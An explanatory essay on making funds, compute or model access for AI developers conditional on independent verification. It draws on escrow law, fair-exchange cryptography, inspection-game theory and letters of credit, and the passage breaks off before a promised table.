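# Third-party verification of AI developers before funds, compute or model access are released

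## The parties, the resource and the condition

Under third-party verification before release, a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) receives a resource only after an independent body, the verifier, has confirmed that the developer met agreed conditions. The resource may be money, computing power or access to another company's AI model. The resource holder, who controls it beforehand, may be an investor, a government, a cloud company or sometimes a rival laboratory. The fullest version adds a fourth party, the escrow agent, who keeps the resource in the meantime, as a solicitor keeps a house buyer's deposit until the sale completes.

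Escrow and independent inspection are both routine in commerce, but it is still uncommon to combine them, using separate parties as escrow agent and verifier, and attach AI safety conditions.

### What a developer builds, and from what

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model over an enormous amount of data and adjust the weights a little after each batch to improve the output. This takes many specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check one another's AI work, calls development large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. People in the field call this processing power compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that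 the chips perform.

A model's finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. Many developers therefore keep the file on machines they control and sell hosted access, in which customers send requests over the internet and get answers without receiving the weights. Others publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight".

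### A hypothetical deal

Take an invented case. An investor promises a developer 100 million dollars, a supplier promises it a supply of chips, and another laboratory promises it access to a model. All of them will deliver only if the developer meets four conditions:

1. It trains nothing above an agreed amount of compute.
2. Named evaluations of its deployed model, meaning tests of what the model can do or tends to do, stay below a threshold.
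3. It stores its weights under specified security.
4. It follows its published safety framework.

These conditions look alike on paper but differ a good deal in what it takes to check them. A developer that claims to have kept to the compute limit is claiming that it never exceeded the limit anywhere. Baker and colleagues split such a claim into two parts. The uses of compute that the developer declares must be true and within the rules, and there must be no undeclared uses. A developer with flawless records for its declared chips could still break the limit on undeclared ones.

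The evaluation threshold is easy to write into a contract because it is a number, but Baker and colleagues warn that a rule of the form "scores Y on a benchmark" may not capture the harm the rule-makers wanted to prevent. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give an example of the same fault in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A standard meant to make a coffee pot electrically safe fails if it covers only the cord and not the heating element, however strictly the inspector applies it.

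Their primer also separates performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure it must withstand, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. The weight-security condition is a design standard. The investor cares that nobody steals the weights, but a verifier can far more easily confirm that the developer installed certain locks than that no thief could beat them.

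The safety framework needs the most care in drafting. Such frameworks tend to consist of what a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. The primer's example of X is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose models stay well short of X can comply by doing little more than running the tests. The developer also wrote the framework and can rewrite it, so the deal has to name a dated version. The framework must also contain something substantive to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside examination of the leading developers, observes that verification has limited value when a company makes only trivial claims, such as that it thought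 about safety before deploying a system.

### From agreement to release

The parties begin by writing down the condition, the evidence that will count, the date, the verifier's name and how confident the verifier must be. The required confidence is easy to forget, but the parties need to set it because no verifier can be certain. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent credence as a level one might accept.

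The resource holder then deposits the resource. For money, this is ordinary escrow, and under California case law the agent's job is narrow. A Court of Appeal opinion on FindLaw describes two views of the escrow holder, as a mere depository who is nobody's agent and as a limited agent of everyone in the deal. Under the limited-agency view, the holder's obligations to each party are limited to following that party's instructions. Underwood Law, a California law firm, adds that the holder generally has no duty to police the depositors' wider affairs. An escrow agent in the hypothetical deal would therefore want an instruction such as "pay on receipt of a certificate signed by the named verifier", which it could follow without knowing anything about AI.

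The developer declares what it did, and the verifier checks the declaration by examining records and machines and talking to people. Brundage and colleagues list what a developer might give auditors access to, including logs of how it allocated compute, versions of the model with few safeguards, board minutes and interviews with staff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, states that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

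Verification has three parts that people tend to treat as one. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish determination (testing, inspecting or auditing to produce evidence), the decision whether the evidence shows that the developer met the requirement, and attestation, which means issuing a statement that it did. A test report provides only the evidence. Someone still has to decide whether a score of 38 against a threshold of 40, with a margin of error of 3, is a pass, and sign a statement of the result.

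If the developer passes the check, the escrow agent releases the resource; otherwise, the agent returns it or continues to hold it. Arms control separates the check from the decision about consequences. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, which decide how to respond. In a release arrangement, the parties have already agreed in the contract what follows from each finding. Escrow also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In nuclear inspection, others may have to presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, whereas a developer that refuses to open its logs gets no certificate and so does not receive the money.

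When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification, through focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to temporary pauses and partial penalties. A contract can copy this by releasing part of a tranche (one instalment of the whole) while the verifier investigates further. If the parties can no longer agree, the escrow agent needs a way to step aside. Under the 2007 text of the California Code, a "mere stakeholder" with no interest in the money can apply to the court when it faces conflicting demands for it.

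Checking continues after the resource is released. In a set of training slides, NIST sums up the purpose of this later surveillance with the question "What about assurances next week?" Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions about AI to become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model and the software around it. They want every finding to come with a validity period and a statement of its assumptions, and to lapse when those assumptions fail. A lapsed finding has consequences for the developer only if the resource holder still has something to withhold.

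### When one body fills two roles

If the investor does its own verifying, it knows what it wants to find out and bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Those are advantages, but if the market has worsened and the investor would rather keep its 100 million dollars, a false alarm (a finding of violation where there was none) gets it out of the deal. A chip supplier that also acts as verifier has the opposite incentive. It earns nothing until it ships, so it has a motive for a false pass, the approval of a real violation. The rival laboratory, if it were the verifier, would get to read the developer's training records.

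ISO/IEC's standard vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), classes a check by the maker of a thing, or by an investor in it, as first-party. A check by a consultant who acts for the maker under the maker's control is also first-party. Purchasers are second parties, and so are regulators who act for the public as users. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in the object. A government that releases chips and inspects the recipient itself is therefore hardly a neutral verifier in this sense, even if its inspectors are honest.

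It can be acceptable for the party that controls a resource to also verify the condition for its release, if that condition is a simple fact. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a proposal in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the compute provider verifies the notification before it grants access to large-scale capacity. The provider has to establish only that a notice exists, so its commercial interests can do little to bias the result. It would be a poor judge of whether a customer's safety practices were adequate.

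Having one body act as both verifier and escrow agent saves a fee, but it gives up the purely mechanical role that makes escrow work. An agent that has formed a view of the developer's conduct is no longer just a neutral holder, and a developer that contests the finding must argue with the body that holds its money. California practice keeps the two roles separate. The California Department of Real Estate treats people who submit inspection reports into an escrow as outsiders to it. The escrow holder owes them good faith and ordinary care but no fiduciary duty.

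When one party fills two roles, it is probably most often the resource holder acting as its own escrow agent. This puts the risk on the developer, which may stay under the compute limit for a year and then find that the investor has put the money elsewhere. The arrangement is hard to avoid with hosted access, because a laboratory cannot deposit a running service with a bank. A warehouse could hold chips in escrow, though hardware loses value while it sits idle.

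Using separate bodies does not guarantee a fair finding. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, and a verifier can have one without the other. NIST notes that third parties have no interest in the deal between buyer and seller but have a financial interest in the assessment, because someone pays them to do it.

### Verification, audit and certification

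Writers on AI use these terms loosely. The table defines each one, mostly following Brundage and colleagues and ISO/IEC, and gives an example from the hypothetical deal.

| Activity | What happens | In the hypothetical deal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Someone measures what a model can do or tends to do | A laboratory runs the named tests and reports the scores |
| Verification | Someone confirms whether a specific claim is true | The verifier confirms that the developer's compute figure is correct |
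| Audit | An independent party examines records, systems and practices against a standard, with non-public information | Auditors compare the developer's conduct with its safety framework |
| Certification | A third party issues a statement that requirements are met | The verifier signs the certificate that the escrow agent is waiting for |
| Self-declaration | The developer issues such a statement about itself | The chief executive signs a letter about weight security |

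Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more widely, for measurements of organisations as well as models. ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, which matters for drafting. Verification applies to claims about events that have already occurred or results that someone has already obtained. Validation applies to claims about an intended future use and confirms only that the claim is plausible. A verifier can confirm that the developer stayed under the compute limit until 30 June, but cannot confirm in June that it will do so in July. An investor who wants July covered therefore has to withhold some of the funds until August.

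Most audits only inform their readers, who weigh them alongside other considerations and decide for themselves what to do. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, in a glossary for a European data-sharing project, reproduces the ISO/IEC wording that a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The release clause supplies that guarantee by tying release to the audit result. The audit must therefore give the escrow agent a yes or a no, even on a borderline result that an informational audit could discuss at length.

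Control over the process also matters more when a release depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An audit meant only to inform is still useful under that influence, though less so. But if the release of 100 million dollars depends on the audit, a developer that can narrow its scope can leave a condition unexamined and still receive the money.

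### What the resource holder can take back

The importance of a check before release depends on the consequences if it is wrong. An investor with a legal right to recover money often can't get it back, because the developer may have already spent it on salaries and electricity. Investors therefore use tranches to limit the possible loss. If the investor pays 100 million dollars in five equal parts and discovers a violation after the second, 40 million is at risk and 60 million is still in escrow.

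A supplier can only partly reverse the release of compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls compute excludable because it is physical and a supplier can restrict it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Suppliers can restrict chips most easily when they keep them in their building and rent them to the developer, since they can then switch them off. Once the supplier delivers the chips, the developer can resell them, and the Board lists smuggling among the problems for any scheme that tracks hardware. Even if the developer only rents the chips, ending the contract stops further training on them but leaves the developer with any model it has already trained, and the developer may be able to rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

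Hosted access is the easiest to withdraw because the laboratory can block further requests by cancelling the developer's credentials. It cannot retrieve the answers its model has already given, some of which the developer may have used to train its own model, but the developer can obtain no more. The laboratory can therefore rely on a lighter check at the start and closer monitoring afterwards.

Published weights are at the other extreme, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, anyone who has the weights may also be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If the other laboratory in the hypothetical deal sent the developer its weights instead of giving it hosted access, it would be relying on the developer's promise to delete them.

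If the developer publishes its model's weights a week after the first payment, it permanently breaks the storage condition, and the evaluation scores are for a version that any user can now alter. The investor can refuse the second payment, but the model will stay in circulation.

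## Why a neutral intermediary helps, and how much must be at stake

Whichever side of the hypothetical deal acts first takes a risk. If the investor pays first, the developer can ignore the conditions, and if the developer complies first, the investor can withhold the money. Computer scientists call this problem fair exchange and study it mostly for items sent over a network, such as signatures, files and electronic money.

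### Why two parties cannot manage alone

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner's *Fair Exchange* defines a fair exchange by three requirements. If both sides follow the protocol and both items match their descriptions, each side gets the other's item. Anyone who follows the protocol eventually either completes the exchange or abandons it. If somebody cheats, or an item doesn't match its description, no honest participant loses anything valuable.

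A 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi shows that two parties who distrust each other cannot meet all three requirements on their own. Suppose a protocol did meet them, with Alice and Bob sending messages in turn. Some message from Bob must be the first that gives Alice enough to reconstruct his item. Bob does not trust her, so he sends it only if he can already reconstruct hers. But then he has her item while she still lacks his, and he could stop there. Cutting the items into smaller pieces does not help, because one side always completes its set first.

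Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain in their survey *Fair Exchange* that the impossibility result of Pagnia and Gärtner (1999), by contrast, doesn't depend on malice. It assumes only that a participant may crash and that messages may take arbitrarily long. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that a fair exchange protocol would also solve distributed consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree on a value, which earlier work had proved impossible under those conditions. The difficulty is that a participant waiting for a message can't tell whether the sender is slow or has crashed.

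These theorems assume that no court can enforce the exchange. Torabi Dashti and Mauw see enforceable law as the main difference between ordinary commerce and electronic exchange, since a buyer who pays and receives nothing can normally sue. An investor and a developer with a signed contract can also sue, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to them. But a court is itself a trusted third party that acts only after the exchange has gone wrong, and Pagnia and colleagues call lawsuits expensive and their outcomes uncertain.

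The anonymous preprint *Two Party Fair Exchange* argues that the impossibility covers only deterministic protocols with perfect security. Its scheme runs many rounds, each with a small chance of delivering both secrets. If one side disappears, the other infers that the successful round has just happened and breaks a deliberately weak encryption to get the missing secret. In the preprint's example, this takes a month, compared with 1,000 years for someone who doesn't know which round succeeded, and the exchange needs about 12,000 rounds on average. The scheme also assumes that both sides put in the right data, which is most of what an investor needs to verify when checking whether a developer kept its promises.

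A simple solution is for both sides to send their items to a third-party trustee, who checks each against its description and forwards both or neither. According to Pagnia and colleagues, the trustee must not conspire with either side and must eventually answer every request. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) adds that it should have no interest beyond completing the exchange and enough leverage to enforce completion. An escrow agent gets its leverage from holding the money, but it has none over the developer's half of the bargain, because the developer cannot deposit its future good conduct. Pagnia and colleagues also point out that one trustee (here, the escrow agent) can perform the exchange while another (the verifier) validates the items.

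### Calling the third party only in a dispute

Sending everything through a third party is burdensome. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed a protocol that uses the third party only when a player cheats or crashes. A player first hands over its signature in an encrypted form that only the third party can open, with a proof that the right signature is inside. The players then try to swap signatures directly. If one fails to deliver, the other can ask the third party to decrypt the missing signature. The protocol still assumes that the third party is honest and eventually available.

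For exchanges of this kind, Pagnia and colleagues advise the owner of a revocable item to send it first, because the trustee can cancel it if the other side does not deliver. Hosted access to a model looks like a good candidate for such an item. Pagnia and colleagues add that only the trustee should be able to revoke it. A laboratory that can cancel the developer's credentials at will could do so even after the developer has met every condition.

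Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, timely protocol of this type, a player who waits before calling the third party gives the opponent an advantage. Torabi Dashti and Mauw's example of a property sale shows how one side can gain from a delay even when the exchange is fair. The seller signs a letter, and when the buyer countersigns it, the property transfers and the buyer promises to pay. Neither can end up with both the property and the money, but the buyer can wait as long as it likes, and meanwhile the seller can't sell to anyone else.

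In the optimistic version of the hypothetical deal, the escrow agent would pay on schedule unless the investor objected, and the verifier would start work only after an objection. This saves fees but relies on the investor noticing that something is wrong. Someone waiting for a signature knows that it hasn't arrived, but nothing alerts an investor when the developer trains a model on undeclared chips. Verifying only after a dispute therefore works much better for visible failures, such as a missing report, than for hidden ones.

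### Paying for a proof

Another approach replaces the intermediary's judgement with mathematics. Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, explain it with Alice, who wants to buy the solution to a Sudoku puzzle from Bob:

1. Bob encrypts the solution with a key and computes the key's hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.
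2. He sends Alice the encrypted solution, the fingerprint and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces her that the solution is correct and that the key will unlock it without revealing either.
3. Alice posts a Bitcoin payment that Bob can claim only by publishing a key with that fingerprint.
4. Bob publishes the key to collect his money, and Alice uses it to read the solution.

Campanelli and colleagues do not think this refutes the impossibility result, because the blockchain, the shared ledger on which Bitcoin runs, acts as the third party. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) makes a similar point about trusted hardware in a user's device, which can act as the third party by proxy.

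The method has proved fragile in practice. The Sudoku software let the buyer generate the proof system's shared parameters, and Campanelli and colleagues wrote a malicious buyer program whose parameters made the proof leak a cell's value before payment. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) stresses that the flaw was in this implementation and did not affect the original 2011 proposal.

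Audits raise a further difficulty, because an investor buying an audit wants the assurance itself. Once the developer has sent a zero-knowledge proof that it passed, the investor has that assurance and can walk away without paying. Campanelli and colleagues therefore designed a variant for services, including auditing and compliance. The seller proves that if the check succeeded, it knows the key that unlocks the payment, and that if the check failed, it almost certainly does not. The buyer learns the result only when the seller claims the money. Fuchsbauer (2019), in *WI is Not Enough*, later showed that the efficient repairs Campanelli and colleagues had proposed were also flawed.

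### Conditions that no program can check

Better cryptography could fix those flaws, but optimistic exchange and contingent payment would both still need a procedure that takes an item and a description and returns true if they match and false if they don't. Such a procedure exists for a Sudoku solution and for a published software package, which a buyer can check against a trusted fingerprint. Pagnia and colleagues give "high performance" as an example of a promise too vague to check formally, and they expect that a complete formal description will often be impossible to write.

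Most conditions in the hypothetical deal have this problem, at least in part. A program can confirm that a particular model file scored 38 on a test, but not that the developer gives its customers the same model. Cryptographic proofs about training might one day establish how much compute a declared run used, but they would not cover undeclared runs. Checking whether the developer followed its safety framework takes some judgement, because someone has to decide whether a mitigation was adequate.

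Even when the parties can write a program to check the item, a worthless item may easily pass. Pagnia and colleagues describe a buyer who wants a text on some subject and has the trustee scan for keywords. A seller who has seen the scanning program can paste together any text that contains the keywords, and the exchange is formally fair even though the buyer gets a worthless text.

### How much the resource holder must withhold

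A verifier that exercises judgement will sometimes be wrong, so the parties need to know whether its finding will still influence the developer. Let D be the value the resource holder withholds and g the developer's gain from violating the conditions. Let p be the chance that the verifier catches a violation and q the chance that it raises a false alarm against a compliant developer. Suppose the developer cares only about expected profit and loses all of D after an adverse finding.

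A compliant developer receives D unless there is a false alarm, so it expects (1 − q)D. A developer that violates the conditions keeps g either way and receives D if the verifier misses the violation, so it expects g + (1 − p)D. Compliance pays better when

(p − q)D > g.

With D at $100 million, p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, a compliant developer expects to receive $90 million, while a violator expects $40 million plus its gain from the violation. The arrangement therefore deters violations that would gain the developer up to $50 million, half the sum in escrow.

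False alarms weaken a developer's incentive to comply as much as missed violations do, because a developer that expects rejection whatever it does has less reason to comply. Cutting the false alarm rate q from 0.1 to zero strengthens the incentive exactly as much as raising the detection rate p from 0.6 to 0.7. A verifier that rejected every developer would deter no violations, even though it would catch them all.

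A more accurate verifier can't make up for a sum that is too small. Since p − q is never more than 1, 100 million dollars can't deter a gain of more than 100 million, even if the verifier is perfect. The table gives the amount that D must exceed for larger gains.

| Gain from violating (g) | p = 0.6, q = 0.1 | p = 0.9, q = 0.05 | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million dollars | 100 million | 59 million | 50 million |
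| 1 billion dollars | 2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |
| 5 billion dollars | 10 billion | 5.9 billion | 5 billion |

If an undeclared training run would win the developer 5 billion dollars' worth of business, an investor with 100 million in escrow has almost no influence over whether the developer goes ahead. The investor could still influence decisions that involve less money, such as whether to pay for better weight security. The stake grows if several resource holders rely on the same certificate, because the developer then loses its money, chips and model access together after an adverse finding. A fine that follows from the finding also adds to D. But an honest developer would lose all three after a false alarm too, so it may refuse to join such a scheme.

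Paying in tranches weakens the deterrent, because every payment reduces D. With five equal payments, the 60 million dollars left after the second deters cheating that would gain the developer up to 30 million. After the fourth, the remaining 20 million deters cheating only for gains of up to 10 million. A larger final payment would keep the deterrent stronger for longer, but the developer would have to finance more of the early work itself.

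### How far to trust a pass or a refusal

The same error rates determine how much a reader can infer from a certificate. Suppose 100 developers apply and 10 have violated their conditions. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the verifier catches 6 of the violators and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 compliant developers.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Compliant | 9 | 81 | 90 |
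| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Most of the rejected developers did nothing wrong. Of the 85 approved, 4 are violators, or just under 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all applicants. An investor who wanted 90 per cent confidence in compliance had it before the verifier began work, because most applicants comply. If half of the 100 had violated their conditions, the same verifier would reject 35 developers, only 5 of them wrongly, but 20 of the 65 it approved would be violators. To interpret a certificate, an investor therefore needs some estimate of how common violations are, as well as the verifier's accuracy.

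That estimate depends in turn on the money at stake. If the ten violators calculated correctly, they are the developers whose gains from violating exceeded 50 million dollars, which made it worth risking the payment. Their violations may well be the ones that matter most.

Because nine of every fifteen rejected developers are compliant, one reform is to give rejected developers a second check and refuse payment only if they fail both. If the errors in the two checks are independent, the chance of a wrongful refusal falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the chance of catching a violator also falls, from 60 per cent to 36 per cent. A payment of 100 million dollars then deters gains of only up to 35 million. Checking everyone twice and refusing payment after a single failure deters gains of up to 65 million but wrongly refuses 19 per cent of compliant developers. In practice the errors will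 rarely be independent, since a second reviewer who reads the same incomplete logs is likely to miss the same violation.

### When the inspector also acts strategically

These calculations assume that the verifier checks every developer with fixed accuracy. But inspections cost money, and an investor who expects to find nothing would rather not pay for one. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that began with arms control in the 1960s and has since spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. It treats the inspector's problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which one decides from imperfect evidence whether something is wrong, to cases where an opponent may have arranged the evidence. A developer that intends to break the compute limit will do it in whatever way the verifier is least likely to notice, so a detection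 rate measured on careless violators overstates p.

Suppose that D, p and q are as before and that the developer would gain 20 million dollars from a violation. An inspection costs the investor 2 million, catching a violation saves it 40 million, and an uninspected developer gets paid. This example ignores what false alarms cost the investor. If the investor were certain of compliance, it would skip the inspection, and a developer that foresaw this would violate the conditions. If the investor were certain of a violation, it would inspect, and the developer would do better to comply. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. The investor inspects 40 per cent of the time, which leaves the developer indifferent between complying and violating. The developer violates the conditions one time in twelve, just often enough for an inspection to pay for itself.

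If the investor doubles D to 200 million dollars, it can halve its inspections to 20 per cent, but the developer still violates the conditions one time in twelve. That rate depends on the cost of an inspection, its accuracy and the harm it prevents, and raising D changes none of these.

*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector who commits in advance to a randomised schedule. The schedule is the same one the inspector would have followed anyway, but the commitment leads the inspected party to act legally for as long as inspections remain. A release contract can provide this commitment by fixing the number of inspections and letting the verifier draw the dates at random, so that the investor can't cancel a visit to save the fee. While money remains in escrow, the developer should also never learn that the verifier has made its last visit.

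The timing of a discovery also matters. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) notes that the two error probabilities are enough to determine the inspector's best test only if the players do not care when things happen. In Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, the inspector's loss grows with the time between a violation and its detection. An investor that pays in stages also loses more when detection is late, because it can no longer withhold the payments it has already made.

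### What the formula takes for granted

The investor has to choose D without knowing g. The developer knows more about its own prospects, and its gain can rise suddenly if a competitor releases a better model. Setting D by the average gain would be a mistake. Suppose a violation is worth 30 million dollars in four cases out of five and 300 million in the fifth. The average is 84 million, which at the usual error rates suggests withholding a little over 168 million. That is more than the common case requires but far too little for the rare one, which requires over 600 million. The developer also acts on its own estimate of p, so a good verifier will deter it little if it believes the verifier is weak.

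D is also smaller than the sum in the contract if the developer can get the money elsewhere. If another investor would supply the same 100 million dollars on terms that cost 15 million more, a refusal costs the developer only 15 million and deters only violations that would gain it up to 7.5 million. If news of a refusal frightens off other investors, D can exceed the contract sum, whether the developer is guilty or innocent.

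The formula further assumes that everyone acts on the verifier's finding. An investor that already owns part of the developer may prefer to pay after an adverse report, since a refusal could sink its own investment. It may also refuse to pay after a clean one. Let r be the chance that it really withholds the money after a failure and s the chance that it really pays after a pass. The condition becomes

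(p − q)(r + s − 1)D > g.

If r and s are both 0.8, the 100 million dollars deters gains of only 30 million instead of 50 million, even though the verifier is just as accurate. A neutral escrow agent that follows the certificate brings both chances closer to 1. In this example, that restores up to 20 million dollars of deterrence. It also removes most of the developer's original worry about performing first.

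An escrow agent protects the investor and the developer from each other, but if the verifier reports a violation and both still want to go ahead, they can usually agree to amend the agent's instructions. An automatic funding gate also gives little protection if the same two parties can replace it. A developer that expects the investor to agree will take the threat of losing the funds less seriously from the start. The contract could require the consent of someone with nothing to gain from the payment, such as a public body or another funder, before anyone waives a condition.

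## Escrow and inspection in trade, construction and software

Merchants, builders and software buyers have long had to settle which party should meet its obligations first, and each trade combines a neutral intermediary with an independent check in its own way. In international trade, the intermediary is usually a bank, which promises to pay from its own funds instead of holding the buyer's money.

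### Payment against documents

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents. Most letters follow the ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), a rulebook from the International Chamber of Commerce. A sale under these rules runs roughly as follows:

1. The buyer asks its bank to issue the credit, which lists the documents the seller must produce. These typically include an invoice, a transport document and an insurance certificate. Once the bank issues the credit, it cannot cancel or change it without the seller's agreement.
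2. The seller ships the goods and presents the documents before the credit expires.
3. The bank has at most five banking days to decide whether the documents appear, on their face, to match the credit.
4. If they match, the bank must pay, even if the buyer is unhappy with the goods. If they don't, it may refuse, but it has to send the seller a single notice listing every discrepancy. A bank that misses the deadline loses the right to object.
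5. The buyer repays the bank and uses the documents to collect the goods.

The five-day limit replaced an earlier allowance of a "reasonable time". According to an article published by the ICC, the drafter who proposed the change wanted to end the uncertainty and needless litigation that the phrase had caused.

The bank's staff don't need to know anything about the goods. A buyer who cares about quality can require an inspection certificate as one of the documents, so that an inspector examines the cargo and the bank checks only the certificate. The hypothetical AI deal divides the work between verifier and escrow agent in the same way.

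The division works only if the buyer drafts the credit carefully. Under the ICC rules, a bank disregards any condition for which the credit names no document. If an investor used a letter of credit to pay a developer and wrote only that the developer "must follow its safety framework", the condition would have no effect on payment. Asking for a certificate from an "independent" auditor would add little, because the rules would then accept a certificate from anyone except the party receiving the money, including a consultant on the developer's payroll. The investor would have to name the auditor and specify what the certificate must state.

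A dispute reported in 1964 shows how the wording can go wrong. The cargo was supposed to be tengusa, a seaweed. The seller presented a document headed "certificate of inspection", which stated that it covered only weight and did not certify what the goods were. The bank hesitated, then paid after the seller agreed to indemnify it.

### When the documents are false

In January 1941 Chester Sztejn and a partner agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders, a company in Lucknow, India. Their letter of credit required an invoice and a bill of lading, which is the shipping company's receipt for the cargo. Transea loaded fifty cases onto a steamship and obtained both documents, which described the cargo as bristles. Sztejn alleged that the cases contained cowhair and rubbish, and sued to stop payment.

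In *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a bank collecting payment for the seller, Transea, asked the New York Supreme Court to dismiss the buyer's claim because the documents were in order. The court refused. It kept the general rule that a bank pays against documents and stays out of disputes about quality, since sellers rely on prompt payment. But it would not extend that rule to protect a seller who had intentionally shipped none of the goods ordered, if the bank learned of the fraud before it paid. The court was ruling on a preliminary motion and had to assume that the allegations of the buyer, Sztejn, were true, so the opinion does not establish what Transea actually shipped.

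The fraud exception is narrow. A bank that pays with reasonable diligence before it hears of the fraud is still protected. The New York Supreme Court also thought that a bank that had bought the seller's claim in good faith should still be paid. In a 1962 case note, Ellinger argued for an even narrower exception, saying that bankers should ignore any fraud that goes beyond the terms of the letter of credit.

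Sztejn's letter of credit did not require an inspection certificate. The shipping company could confirm that it had loaded fifty cases, but an inspector would have had to open them to find the rubbish. Without an inspection, the fraud exception helps only a buyer who discovers the fraud some other way before the bank pays.

### When the documents are merely wrong

Honest sellers also fail the bank's check most of the time. In *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions*, Mann (2000) reports that bankers and lawyers told him sellers usually present documents that are late, incomplete or inconsistent with the credit. When he examined 500 randomly selected transactions, the documents conformed in only 27 per cent of them, but buyers waived the defects in all but one of the remaining cases. The ICC Academy, the training arm of the International Chamber of Commerce, says discrepancies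 remain common.

If the buyers waived defects because they were satisfied with the goods, most of the discrepancies were false alarms. A bank that applied the letter of credit strictly and never asked for a waiver would have refused nearly three-quarters of the sellers.

Legal scholars disagree about why anyone pays for a letter of credit when the seller's documents so often fail to meet its terms. Mann argues that the bank's willingness to issue the credit signals that the buyer is reliable. Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, objects that a letter of reference from the bank would give the same signal for much less money. He stresses that the buyer also takes a risk, since it may pay for goods that are defective or never leave port. In his view, the letter of credit is a compromise between payment in advance and payment after delivery. A defect in the documents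 may even help the buyer, who can waive it if the seller has performed and use it to refuse payment if not.

Sellers then depend on the buyer's discretion. Corré (2000), in *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence*, argues that buyers grant waivers because they still owe the price under the sale contract and would damage their reputations by refusing. He expects more buyers to insist on the strict terms when they have little future business with the seller to protect.

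An AI developer could face the same risk if the verifier's certificate gave the wrong version number for the model. An escrow agent with strict instructions would have to refuse payment, leaving the decision to the investor, who may already want to withdraw. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring few documents and letting the developer correct a clerical error without repeating the whole check. The contract should also specify what happens to later payments if one is missed. Under the ICC rules, a seller who misses one scheduled instalment loses the credit for that instalment and all later ones, which would be harsh for a developer whose auditor was a week late.

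### Inspecting imports for governments

Governments have also hired private inspectors to find out how much duty importers owe. Under pre-shipment inspection, a company examines goods in the exporting country, assesses their value and tariff classification, and reports to the importing government. According to Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, the Swiss company SGS set up the first programme in 1985, for Indonesia. By the end of 2000, fifty countries had tried it. Inspectors typically charged about 1 per cent of the value of the goods. Customs officers in the importing country still collected the duty, so a corrupt officer could ignore the report.

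Even so, the programmes seem to have raised revenue. Yang found that import duty collections rose by 15 to 30 per cent in the first five years, a gain of 2.6 times the cost of a typical programme. Other tax revenues barely changed, so a general economic upturn is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when he compared only years in which the same national leader, finance minister and customs chief were in office. Some other change in customs practice could still account for part of the increase.

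Import inspection had less encouraging results in the Philippines. From late 1989 the government required inspection for imports from nine Asian countries but exempted shipments declared at less than $5,000. Importers split shipments or understated their value to get under the limit. In 1990 the government cut the threshold to $2,500 and then to $500. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compared these imports with those from other countries, which needed no inspection.

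The crackdown closed the loophole, and the share of imports arriving in shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. But the share going to export processing zones, where licensed factories could bring in materials without duty or inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same. The shift was larger for goods with high tariffs, which suggests that importers were avoiding the duty and not just the delay of an inspection. Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer could move its factory into a zone.

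A simple model in the same paper explains who switches. An importer owes duty T on all its goods and smuggles a share s of them. It saves Ts but bears a cost of cs², which rises steeply as it smuggles more, plus a fixed cost F for setting up the method. Its best choice is to smuggle a share T/(2c), for a profit of

T²/(4c) − F.

Suppose splitting shipments has no fixed cost, and c is 200,000 dollars before the crackdown and 400,000 after it. Using a zone has a fixed cost of 40,000 dollars but a c of only 125,000. These invented figures give the following results for a large and a small importer.

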